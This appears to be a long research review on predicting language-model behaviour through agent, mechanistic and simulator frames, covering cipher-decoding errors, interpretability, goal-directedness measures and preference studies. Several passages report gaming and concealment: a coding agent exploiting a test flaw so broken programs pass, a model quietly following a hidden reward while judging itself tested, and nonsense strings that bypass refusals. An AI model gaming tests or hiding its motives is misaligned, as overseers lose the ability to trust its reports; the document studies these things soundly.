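One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The same steps decode any message, so a person who can decode one sentence can decode another of the same length. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13% correctly when the answer was a jumble, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

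McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to explain why they expected this:

*P*(answer | code) ∝ *P*(code | answer) × *P*(answer).

If a network had learned the cipher perfectly, *P*(code | answer) would be zero for every answer except the right one, and the likelihood of the answer as English would not matter. But networks learn the cipher imperfectly, so several answers remain possible. Suppose that the right answer fits the code ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as likely to occur in English. The wrong answer is then ten times as probable overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave much as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

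GPT-4's mistakes seem to result from such a contest. It decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." A person who miscounted the letters would probably have produced gibberish.

They also predicted that common tasks would be easier than equally simple rare ones. People on internet forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and this cipher appears online about 60 times as often as a shift of 2. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both decoded the shift of 13 much more accurately than the shift of 2. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

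McCoy and colleagues' approach differs from the agent frame, although they call it teleological, from the Greek word for a goal, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* classifies it as an analysis of what problem a system solves. The goal belongs to the training, and the predictions concern the habits that training leaves behind. An agent that wanted to produce likely text might ask for easier messages, but *Embers of Autoregression* predicts only that the model will make more mistakes on the hard ones.

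McCoy and colleagues claimed that unlikely messages are harder for language models to decode than likely ones, not that models cannot decode them. Their claim can remain true as models improve. They chose tasks that they expected to cause mistakes, so their results don't show how large the effect is in everyday use.

### Whether reasoning models still show it

In September 2024 OpenAI released a version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy and colleagues tested their prediction on this differently trained model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model decoded 47% of the least likely messages and 92% of the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

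The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1, but it came back when the tasks were harder. o1 sorted ordinary word lists equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with *i*, it did much better at alphabetical order. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but it needed far more reasoning than with first letters.

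*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) partly shows how this happens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correctly decoded a message written in a cipher, but its output repeatedly included doubts about the answer because it "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a message in the cipher, the model failed in all five attempts.

McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its reinforcement learning and its remaining weakness to text prediction. This explanation is plausible, but it would also have fitted a larger or smaller effect, because nobody had said in advance how much each kind of training should matter. The direction of the effect did test the theory, which would have been in serious doubt if o1 had decoded jumbled words better than ordinary sentences.

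These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Many AI agents can also run code, which McCoy and colleagues suggested as a remedy, and a short program decodes every message equally well. So a prediction based on a model's training to predict text may hold for the language model alone but fail for the larger system that contains it.

### Mistakes unlike a person's

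When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its private reasoning that this was correct. It then answered "No" and said the sum was incorrect, before saying it was actually correct and apologising for the confusion. A system whose goal was to answer correctly would have said yes, and so would almost any person it might be imitating.

Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, attribute this case to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. This bias is an input-output regularity, and it predicts that the model should also tend to start with "No" when someone asks whether 4 + 2 = 6.

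Marks and colleagues do not think that such mistakes refute the persona view. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author might have wanted the character to be wrong, or might not have known the right temperature. Or the author might have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as to send a coded message through the numbers in the book. Only in the last case would the author be doing something other than portraying the character. Similarly, they argue that a network that miscounts the letters in a word is "trying" to portray a knowledgeable assistant but lacks the ability.

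Lack of knowledge cannot explain the arithmetic case, since the reasoning contained the right answer. Marks and colleagues suggest instead that the network has conflicting information about the Assistant, predicting both that the Assistant will be knowledgeable and that it will say "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare this to an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

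Strange answers can't count against the persona view if all of them can be explained as bad performances. But the reply suggests some tests. If the model answers "No" because it suspects a trick, it should stop doing so when the user explains that the question comes from a child's homework. If it keeps answering "No" whatever anyone says about the question or the Assistant, the answer looks more like a habit triggered by certain wording. If these mistakes come from a lack of ability, they should become rarer as networks get better at portraying people. If a network wrote flawless dialogue for a fictional maths teacher but kept making inhuman mistakes as the Assistant, and the conflicting-information explanation had also failed its test, that would count heavily against the reply.

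Even if the reply is true, it is less useful for prediction, because it explains why a network might portray a character badly but not which mistakes it will make. It also doesn't help when the network stops playing the character altogether. For example, Marks and colleagues mention that AI assistants asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times have eventually started to produce text resembling their training data. Knowing the Assistant's character would not have been enough to predict this.

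Adversarial inputs raise the same problem. Some strings of apparent nonsense make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that this happens because the network predicts that the Assistant would become more obliging after reading nonsense. They compare the effect to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the author drunk. Researchers have found such strings with an automated search that uses the network's internal numbers and requires no theory of the Assistant's character or goals.

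### How much researchers can learn from inside

A complete account of a network's circuits would predict all of these mistakes, but it is easy to find explanations that only look convincing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that popular methods for studying AI, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks whose internal numbers are random. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The persona features described earlier passed one such test, since strengthening random features almost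 never made a model misbehave.

Some of the main interpretability groups have become less ambitious. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

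Researchers at the company Goodfire are more hopeful. An early study of an image network found a neuron, one of its basic units, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Findings like this persuaded many people that networks mix unrelated things arbitrarily. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that those people misread the evidence. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions of individual neurons in language models help predict when those neurons will be active. This could make circuits much easier to find, though predicting a single neuron is still far from predicting what an agent will do over a day's work.

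### Translating activity into words

Lindsey reported more progress in translating a network's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to write a description of a list of numbers that records the network's activity at one point, and the other learns to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the higher the reward for the description. After training, the recovered numbers captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

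In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the translations, the model represented even numbers as rewarded and the situation as a possible test. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, turned the edited text back into numbers and used them to alter the network's activity, the model became much more likely to give an odd number.

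These translations sound like descriptions of an agent with knowledge, suspicions and an interest in rewards. This is probably partly because of how researchers make the translator. They start with a copy of a language model, which learned from people's writing, and first train it on summaries written by another language model. People normally explain behaviour by what someone knows and wants, so the translator has already learned to describe behaviour this way. It also has to fit as much information as it can into a short text, and "It thinks the user is Russian" conveys a lot in six words.

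A different tool can give a less agent-like picture of the same activity. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a network represents at each stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how to improve it. Someone reading a list that contains "even" and "reward" must still decide whether the network believes anything about those concepts.

But the vocabulary may also be there because it describes the model accurately. A network that predicts what people write needs some way to represent what they believe and want, as Andreas argued, and it could use the same representations for the Assistant. The experiment with odd numbers supports this, because editing the part of the translation about rewards changed what the model did. In such cases, we can use the mechanistic frame to identify a belief and the agent frame to predict a choice from it. Researchers have also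 found signs of planning inside networks, which a later section discusses.

The translations cannot be taken at face value because they often contain invented details, such as a Korean king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations were more often right about general themes than about specific details, and that claims recurring at several points in the text were also more often right. They could check these claims against the text. For claims about what the model believed, they could only test whether the translations changed as expected, for example by mentioning tests more often when the model was being tested.

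One way to look for goals directly is to train a program to distinguish goal-directed systems from others by their internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that somebody must first decide which examples count as goal-directed and exactly what each goal is. For example, a tennis player who wants to win may be hard to tell from one who wants to win by a wide margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if they are right, a goal found inside a network can still be useful if it predicts what the system does next.

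### Detail and reach

The circuit behind the answer 491 explains the individual digits, but finding it took specialised tools, and it covers only one kind of question. *Embers of Autoregression* applies to a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody has tried, but it predicts only which ones will produce more mistakes. A goal can cover even more situations, such as the missing software library in the earlier coding agent example. But knowing that an agent wants to pass its tests would not help predict that it would deny that 3 + 5 = 8.

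Some researchers look for broader regularities by treating language models as dynamical systems, an approach described in a later section. For now, the best description depends on what someone needs to know. A school that wants a chatbot to mark arithmetic homework can test it on a few hundred sums and discover its habit of saying "No". A company that wants to give an agent access to its servers cannot test every situation the agent will meet, so it needs a description that still applies in new situations, even if it doesn't predict some of the agent's odder mistakes.

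## Scoring an agent description against its rivals

Comparing a short account of a system's goal with a long account of its habits requires a common score. One option is to turn each description into probabilities for the system's next action, then check which description assigned more probability to what the system actually did. Orseau and colleagues worked this out in full for a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and an observer who sees only the path has to decide whether to describe the triangle as heading for a balloon or as reacting to whatever is in front of it.

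### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues use "device" to mean a system that merely reacts. Their device has a rule for each situation, defined only by the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible moves make 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are about 280 trillion sets of rules, not counting rules that are partly random.

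They average over all of these to get what statisticians call a mixture, which estimates each rule from the triangle's past moves. The first time the triangle is in a situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it turns left, the probability of turning left in that situation rises to 2/5, then to 3/6 after a second left turn and 4/7 after a third.

The agent description is also a mixture. It gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon, and a program works out the best moves towards each balloon from every square. The agent makes a best move with some fixed probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise makes one of the other moves. Averaging over these probabilities lets the mixture also adjust to the triangle's competence. If the triangle makes a best move every time, the predicted probability that it will do so again rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4.

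Before seeing any moves, Orseau and colleagues give the agent and the device a probability of one half each. The equal priors cancel, so Bayes' theorem becomes

*P*(agent | path) = *P*(path | agent) / ( *P*(path | agent) + *P*(path | device) ).

The probability of a whole path is tiny, so it is reported as a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability with the minus sign removed. Lower scores are better, and a description that scores one point lower than another gives the path about 2.7 times the probability.

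| Path | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for the device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for the agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for the agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for the device |
| Changing balloons midway, agent with one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | A trillion to 1 for the device |
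| Changing balloons midway, agent allowed to switch | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for the agent |

For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and *e* to the power of 6.85 is about 940. The odds favor the agent even more on the slow path, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. That balloon was hard to reach, so a system without a goal would have been unlikely to arrive there.

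Such odds only compare the two descriptions with each other. On the random path, the device description led 12 to 1, but both descriptions did worse than a forecast that gave every move a probability of 1/4, which would have scored 138.6 over 100 steps.

In the last two rows, the triangle sets off towards one balloon and turns to another before arriving. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal explains this very badly, and the device description scores far better. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, the agent description scores better. The triangle's moves are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which kinds of agent one allows.

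The comparison also depends on which devices count as rivals. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every device that a computer program could describe, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so an agent description could never outscore the devices by more than a margin set by the length of the planner's code. Giving less weight to slow programs restores the difference, because planning takes time. But if the agent description isn't penalized for its planning time, almost anything may look like an agent, so they suggest penalizing the goals to compensate.

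The method can still be useful, but its odds compare only the hypotheses that somebody has listed, and this comparison had just two lists. Orseau and colleagues deliberately left out Dennett's design stance, and a simulator frame can't be meaningfully applied to a triangle on a grid.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems with this approach. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, a direct description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could describe it more briefly. The method also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it can't distinguish a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe from something that wants to stop the water.

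The rock would not change if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently and they had a chance to find out.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, choosing right works only 30% of the time, while choosing left works 70%. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will start choosing left, but one that just has a habit of going right will not.

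Further changes can separate what the mouse wants from what helps it get what it wants. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions, while the finished policy usually does not.

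Language models are an awkward case because their networks normally stay fixed while people use them, but they may still change their behaviour in response to what they read. Researchers can test this by telling a model that a command now deletes files instead of copying them and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a recommender that other researchers had designed to avoid manipulating people. The recommender is scored on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not on real clicks. But if developers fit that model to data from past users, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and so change what the recommender learns to show. By the definition, the system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Anyone predicting the system's behavior would have to know how the developers obtained the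 user model, which a diagram of the original design did not make clear.

The method is proven to find the right agents and goals, but the proof assumes that agents respond perfectly to every change. The method can also treat two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot assistant, as one. Its result also depends on what the experimenters choose to measure. If they record the mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the position will look like the goal.

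### How much better than chance?

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance to measure goal-directedness by degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

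Their mouse also starts in the middle, but there is no ice. It can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To turn this goal into predictions, one needs some account of how an imperfect cheese-seeker behaves. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that the mouse could achieve, and for each level they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. In a single decision, the probability of each action is then proportional to

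exp(β × the action's expected utility),

where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. MEG uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln *p*(action) − ln(1/*k*) ],

where *p*(action) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the action taken, and *k* is the number of possible actions.

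For this mouse, the predicted probability of going to the cheese is *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β). The best prediction makes this equal to 0.8, which requires *e*^2β = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing between two directions gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. A mouse that always goes to the cheese can be predicted perfectly, with an average log probability of 0, so its MEG is 0.69 nats.

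These figures measure the strength of the evidence. Each trip by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than wandering at random, so ten trips raise the odds about a thousandfold. Ten typical trips by the 80% mouse raise them only about sevenfold. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

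Any perfectly consistent behaviour gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to the actions themselves, as with Shah's trivial utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. For a coding agent, one could instead measure goal-directedness towards an effect of that text, such as whether a program passes its tests.

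Another test of the measure used a small grid where an agent has to cross from one corner to the other without falling off a cliff. When the target was a single square, an agent that played perfectly scored 37.8 for the true goal. With targets two to four times as long, scores for the true goal were between 16.8 and 21.4, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When a program instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the program found the narrower goal of reaching the nearest part of the target.

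The results also depend on assumptions about the agent's mistakes. In another test, the agent ignored its best move a tenth of the time. The true goal scored only 2.4, while the best goal the search found scored 26.1. This is probably because MEG treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to blunder next to the cliff as anywhere else.

MEG's main limitation for comparing frames is that it compares a goal with chance, not with the best rival description. Suppose most of the 80% mouse's mistakes happen just after it has eaten. Someone who knew this might predict its direction correctly 90% of the time, with an average log probability of −0.33. The goal would then be the worse description by about 0.18 nats, but its MEG would still be 0.19. In a real example, the goal of winning would get a respectable score for the moves of chess players on Lichess,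 but Maia predicted those moves better than Stockfish did.

MEG also describes behaviour only in the circumstances measured, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after deliberate changes, as in *Discovering Agents*, might distinguish a real goal from one that happened to fit the behaviour, but they left this for later work.

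### A probe for goal-directedness

Another way to avoid inventing a goal to fit the behaviour is to look inside the network. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a program to recognise goal-directed systems without knowing their goals. They reasoned that a goal-directed policy should do well when rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few situations earn anything, since it then has to look far ahead. Their measure is the ratio

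*G* = *P*(policy | sparse rewards) / *P*(policy | rewards everywhere).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, but one can train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a new policy came from sparse rewards, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

For language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on answers to maths problems. During training, they scored the dense version on every token (a word or part of a word) and the sparse versions on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each answer. A classifier learned to distinguish these versions by their internal activity, and it still put them in the right order when the models had been trained on a different set of maths problems.

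So the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but it is doubtful that the trace is goal-directedness. A model that learns from one random token of an answer still only predicts tokens. It gets less feedback than a model that learns from all of them, but its goal is no more distant. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier might be detecting side effects of fine-tuning, and that nobody has a reliable set of goal-directed and undirected models to check it against.

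A related classifier for a simulated taxi failed a more direct test. The test took policies that had learned to deliver passengers and altered 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the working ones.

### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise both MEG and this kind of probe. One objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not run to cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow. This problem arose in the cliff experiment, where the search found a narrower goal than the real one.

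One reply is to create situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. If the mouse ignores a yellow sponge, it is not just after yellow things. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but a predictor needs only those that matter for the question at hand. Someone trying to keep the mouse out of a larder doesn't need to know whether it prefers cheddar. For a coding agent, the flawed tests described earlier would help distinguish a goal of passing the tests from a goal of writing a working program.

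Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures confuse lacking a goal with being unable to achieve it. In a grid without cheese, no route is better than any other, so a hungry mouse and an aimless one look the same. If a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, nobody can tell whether it wanted to go there. MEG gives every mouse zero in such cases. This is reasonable if zero means that the test provided no evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence as a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers could easily fix such problems, for example by first measuring a system's abilities and then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. A later section describes tests of language models that do this.

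A system may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They trained probes on its internal activity to find roughly where it represented itself and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with this internal map. A move that looks foolish can be sensible given a mistaken map, so such probes can help to distinguish bad information from a failure to pursue the goal.

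Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about several interacting agents is harder to answer. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the time needed to calculate the best strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions. AI agents increasingly work in teams and deal with people, so such interactions are normal for them.

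A predictor can sometimes avoid solving the whole game by treating the second mouse's recorded habits as part of the environment and working out what would best serve the first mouse's goal. This should work while those habits stay the same, and fail when the second mouse begins to adapt.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put several agents in a realistic simulation and observe how they behave, without assuming goals. That avoids the calculation, but it reveals behavior only in situations somebody thought to simulate. They concede that the ways people use AI agents will keep changing, so a simulation may not stay relevant.

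They claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their broadest argument is that any measure describes how well a system fits the formalism the observer chose. The switching triangle supports them, since the verdict reversed when Orseau and colleagues changed the list of agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out in response that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because its definition specifies which candidate goals it covers.

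This answer is mostly enough for prediction. A weather forecast's score also depends on whether the forecast is for rain or temperature, and on how finely the map is divided. Two forecasters can still compete fairly if they agree on these things beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

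They also report an experiment as evidence against internal probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's probe, which used a network's activity while it processed text. Networks with very different weights can perform the same calculation, so their activity may be similar even when a classifier finds no similarity in their weights.

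### What a fair contest would look like

In a fair contest, separate teams would predict the behaviour of one current language model working as an agent, each team using a different description of it. Every team would have the same records of the model's past behaviour, the same time and the same computing power. For each new situation, the teams would assign probabilities to the same list of possible outcomes before anyone ran the model. The organisers would then run the model many times in each situation and score the teams by negative log likelihood, the measure Orseau and colleagues used.

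Each team would have to fix its hypotheses in advance, so that nobody could add goal-switching after seeing the triangle turn round. The scoring would limit how many hypotheses a team could usefully include. With *k* equally weighted goals, the penalty for not knowing which one is right is at most ln *k* points, which is 1.4 for four goals and 6.9 for a thousand. The same penalty would apply to a list of characters or habits.

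A fair comparison is harder to make for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that people can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and a model that only produces text takes no actions to compare with its words. Evaluators should therefore control what information the model gets, and score what it does to files, tests and accounts rather than what it writes about its intentions.

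The organisers would also need to create situations where the frames lead to different predictions. Suppose a coding agent has often exploited a flaw that lets broken programs pass their tests. The agent team attributes this to a goal of passing the tests, and the other teams have their own explanations.

| What the organisers change | Prediction from the goal of passing the tests | A rival prediction |
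|---|---|---|
| They tell the agent that a second set of tests, without the flaw, will decide the result | It stops exploiting the flaw | Mechanistic frame: it continues, if training has made this a habit |
| They make the earlier messages sound like the work of a scrupulous programmer, and leave the tests alone | It exploits the flaw as often as before | Simulator frame: it exploits the flaw less often |
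| They forbid it to edit the test files | It looks for another way to make the tests pass, even a forbidden one | Tool frame: it works within the new limits |

The first change applies the idea behind *Discovering Agents*, since it alters what an action achieves and tells the system about the change. It would not distinguish the agent frame from the simulator frame, because a simulated dishonest character would also stop cheating once cheating no longer helped it. The second change is meant to distinguish them.

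The organisers should also check separately whether the model has the skills each prediction assumes. Accuracy depends on how specific a prediction must be, so they should report separate scores for predicting the agent's next command, whether it finishes the task and whether it breaks a rule.

The contest would also need three baselines. The first would be chance, as in MEG, and the second would be how often each outcome occurred in the past. The third would be a team that sees the same records but gets no instructions about which frame to use. If the agent team could not beat this team, thinking about goals would not have improved on what people, or another AI model, would have predicted anyway. Because the frames are compatible, the organisers could also test whether adding the agent team's predictions to the best rival's improves them, which might happen even if the agent team lost every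 round.

A brief search of research papers found no study that scored an agent description of a modern language model against rival descriptions. The search did not cover forums or news, so one may exist. Orseau and colleagues came closest in method by scoring two descriptions on the same behaviour, but they studied the behaviour of a triangle. Smolin and Wilder made predictions about language models in new situations, but inferred only the models' beliefs.

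Arghal and colleagues studied a language model acting in a grid, but they compared its moves with the best possible route, not with predictions from another frame. One version of the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. We would not expect this from a model whose goal was to reach the square. We might expect it under the simulator frame, since a key in a game or story is usually there for someone to collect, but this explanation comes after the fact.

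## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

Several groups have run a simpler test than the contest just described. They measure a language model's preferences in one setting, then check whether those preferences predict its behaviour in another. If treating a model as a goal-directed agent is useful, its choices between outcomes should indicate what it will recommend, refuse and work hard for.

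### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". Because answers can vary, they asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

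They then looked for numbers that would reproduce these frequencies. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, as if the model drew a slightly different utility from a bell curve every time it considered the outcome. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below the number in brackets.

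Suppose, with invented figures, that a model chooses a fall in world poverty over a parrot 84% of the time, and a parrot over a kayak 69% of the time. If the spreads make the denominator equal to 1, the utility of the fall in poverty is 1 point above the parrot's, and the parrot's is 0.5 points above the kayak's. The fall in poverty is therefore 1.5 points above the kayak, and the model should choose it over the kayak 93% of the time. This is a prediction, because nobody has asked the model about that pair yet. If the model chose the kayak half of the time, these utilities would be wrong.

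Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of the choices that 23 models made between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, and used them to predict the remaining choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, although the model might deny this preference if asked directly.

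Another test used a less restricted kind of question, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is some evidence that the utilities carry over to other questions, but the test still measured only stated choices, not actions.

The main criticism of the method is that the preferences it measures may not predict behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that many of the outcomes are abstract or unrealistic, and that the model faces no consequences from its answer. People's stated preferences often differ from what they choose when they have to live with the result, and the same could be true of AI systems. The answer format may also matter, since models forced to pick a letter sometimes express different opinions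 than they do in open conversation.

### Orderly choices and irrelevant details

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. One might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter.

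A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which the scores are utilities and the chooser picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added to each. So there are always utilities that fit a language model's answer to any one question, much as Shah could write a utility function for a twitching robot. They are useful for prediction only if they stay the same when the question changes.

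In some ways the models' choices were consistent. They almost always rejected a portfolio that had both higher risk and lower return than another, preferred A to C if they preferred A to B and B to C, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. All twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees, so knowing which company made a model would help predict its investments.

But irrelevant details could also change a portfolio's score, such as its place in the list or the addition of a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one already there. These details usually changed how strongly a model preferred an option, and changed which one it chose only when two options were nearly tied. A utility function should therefore predict a model's choices well when it has a clear preference, but badly when the options are close.

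### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues wanted the choices to have consequences, so they made 20 models from ten companies start on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. In a third, they chose between pieces of professional work from different industries, and the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens without warning.

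The models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the two tasks required about the same amount of writing. More capable models tended to show a larger difference. This trend was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83), but among the nine that do not, it could have been due to chance.

They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The effect was about as large as if they chose such a question one time in seven over an otherwise similar one. In the professional tasks, they preferred scientific and technical work to real estate.

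The result closest to a test of prediction comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues let the models write anything. The models mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory, attention and silence. The researchers then had a language model write questions that would call for essays like these, and mixed them with real questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the essay questions to every kind of real question, so the models' free writing predicted which questions they would prefer.

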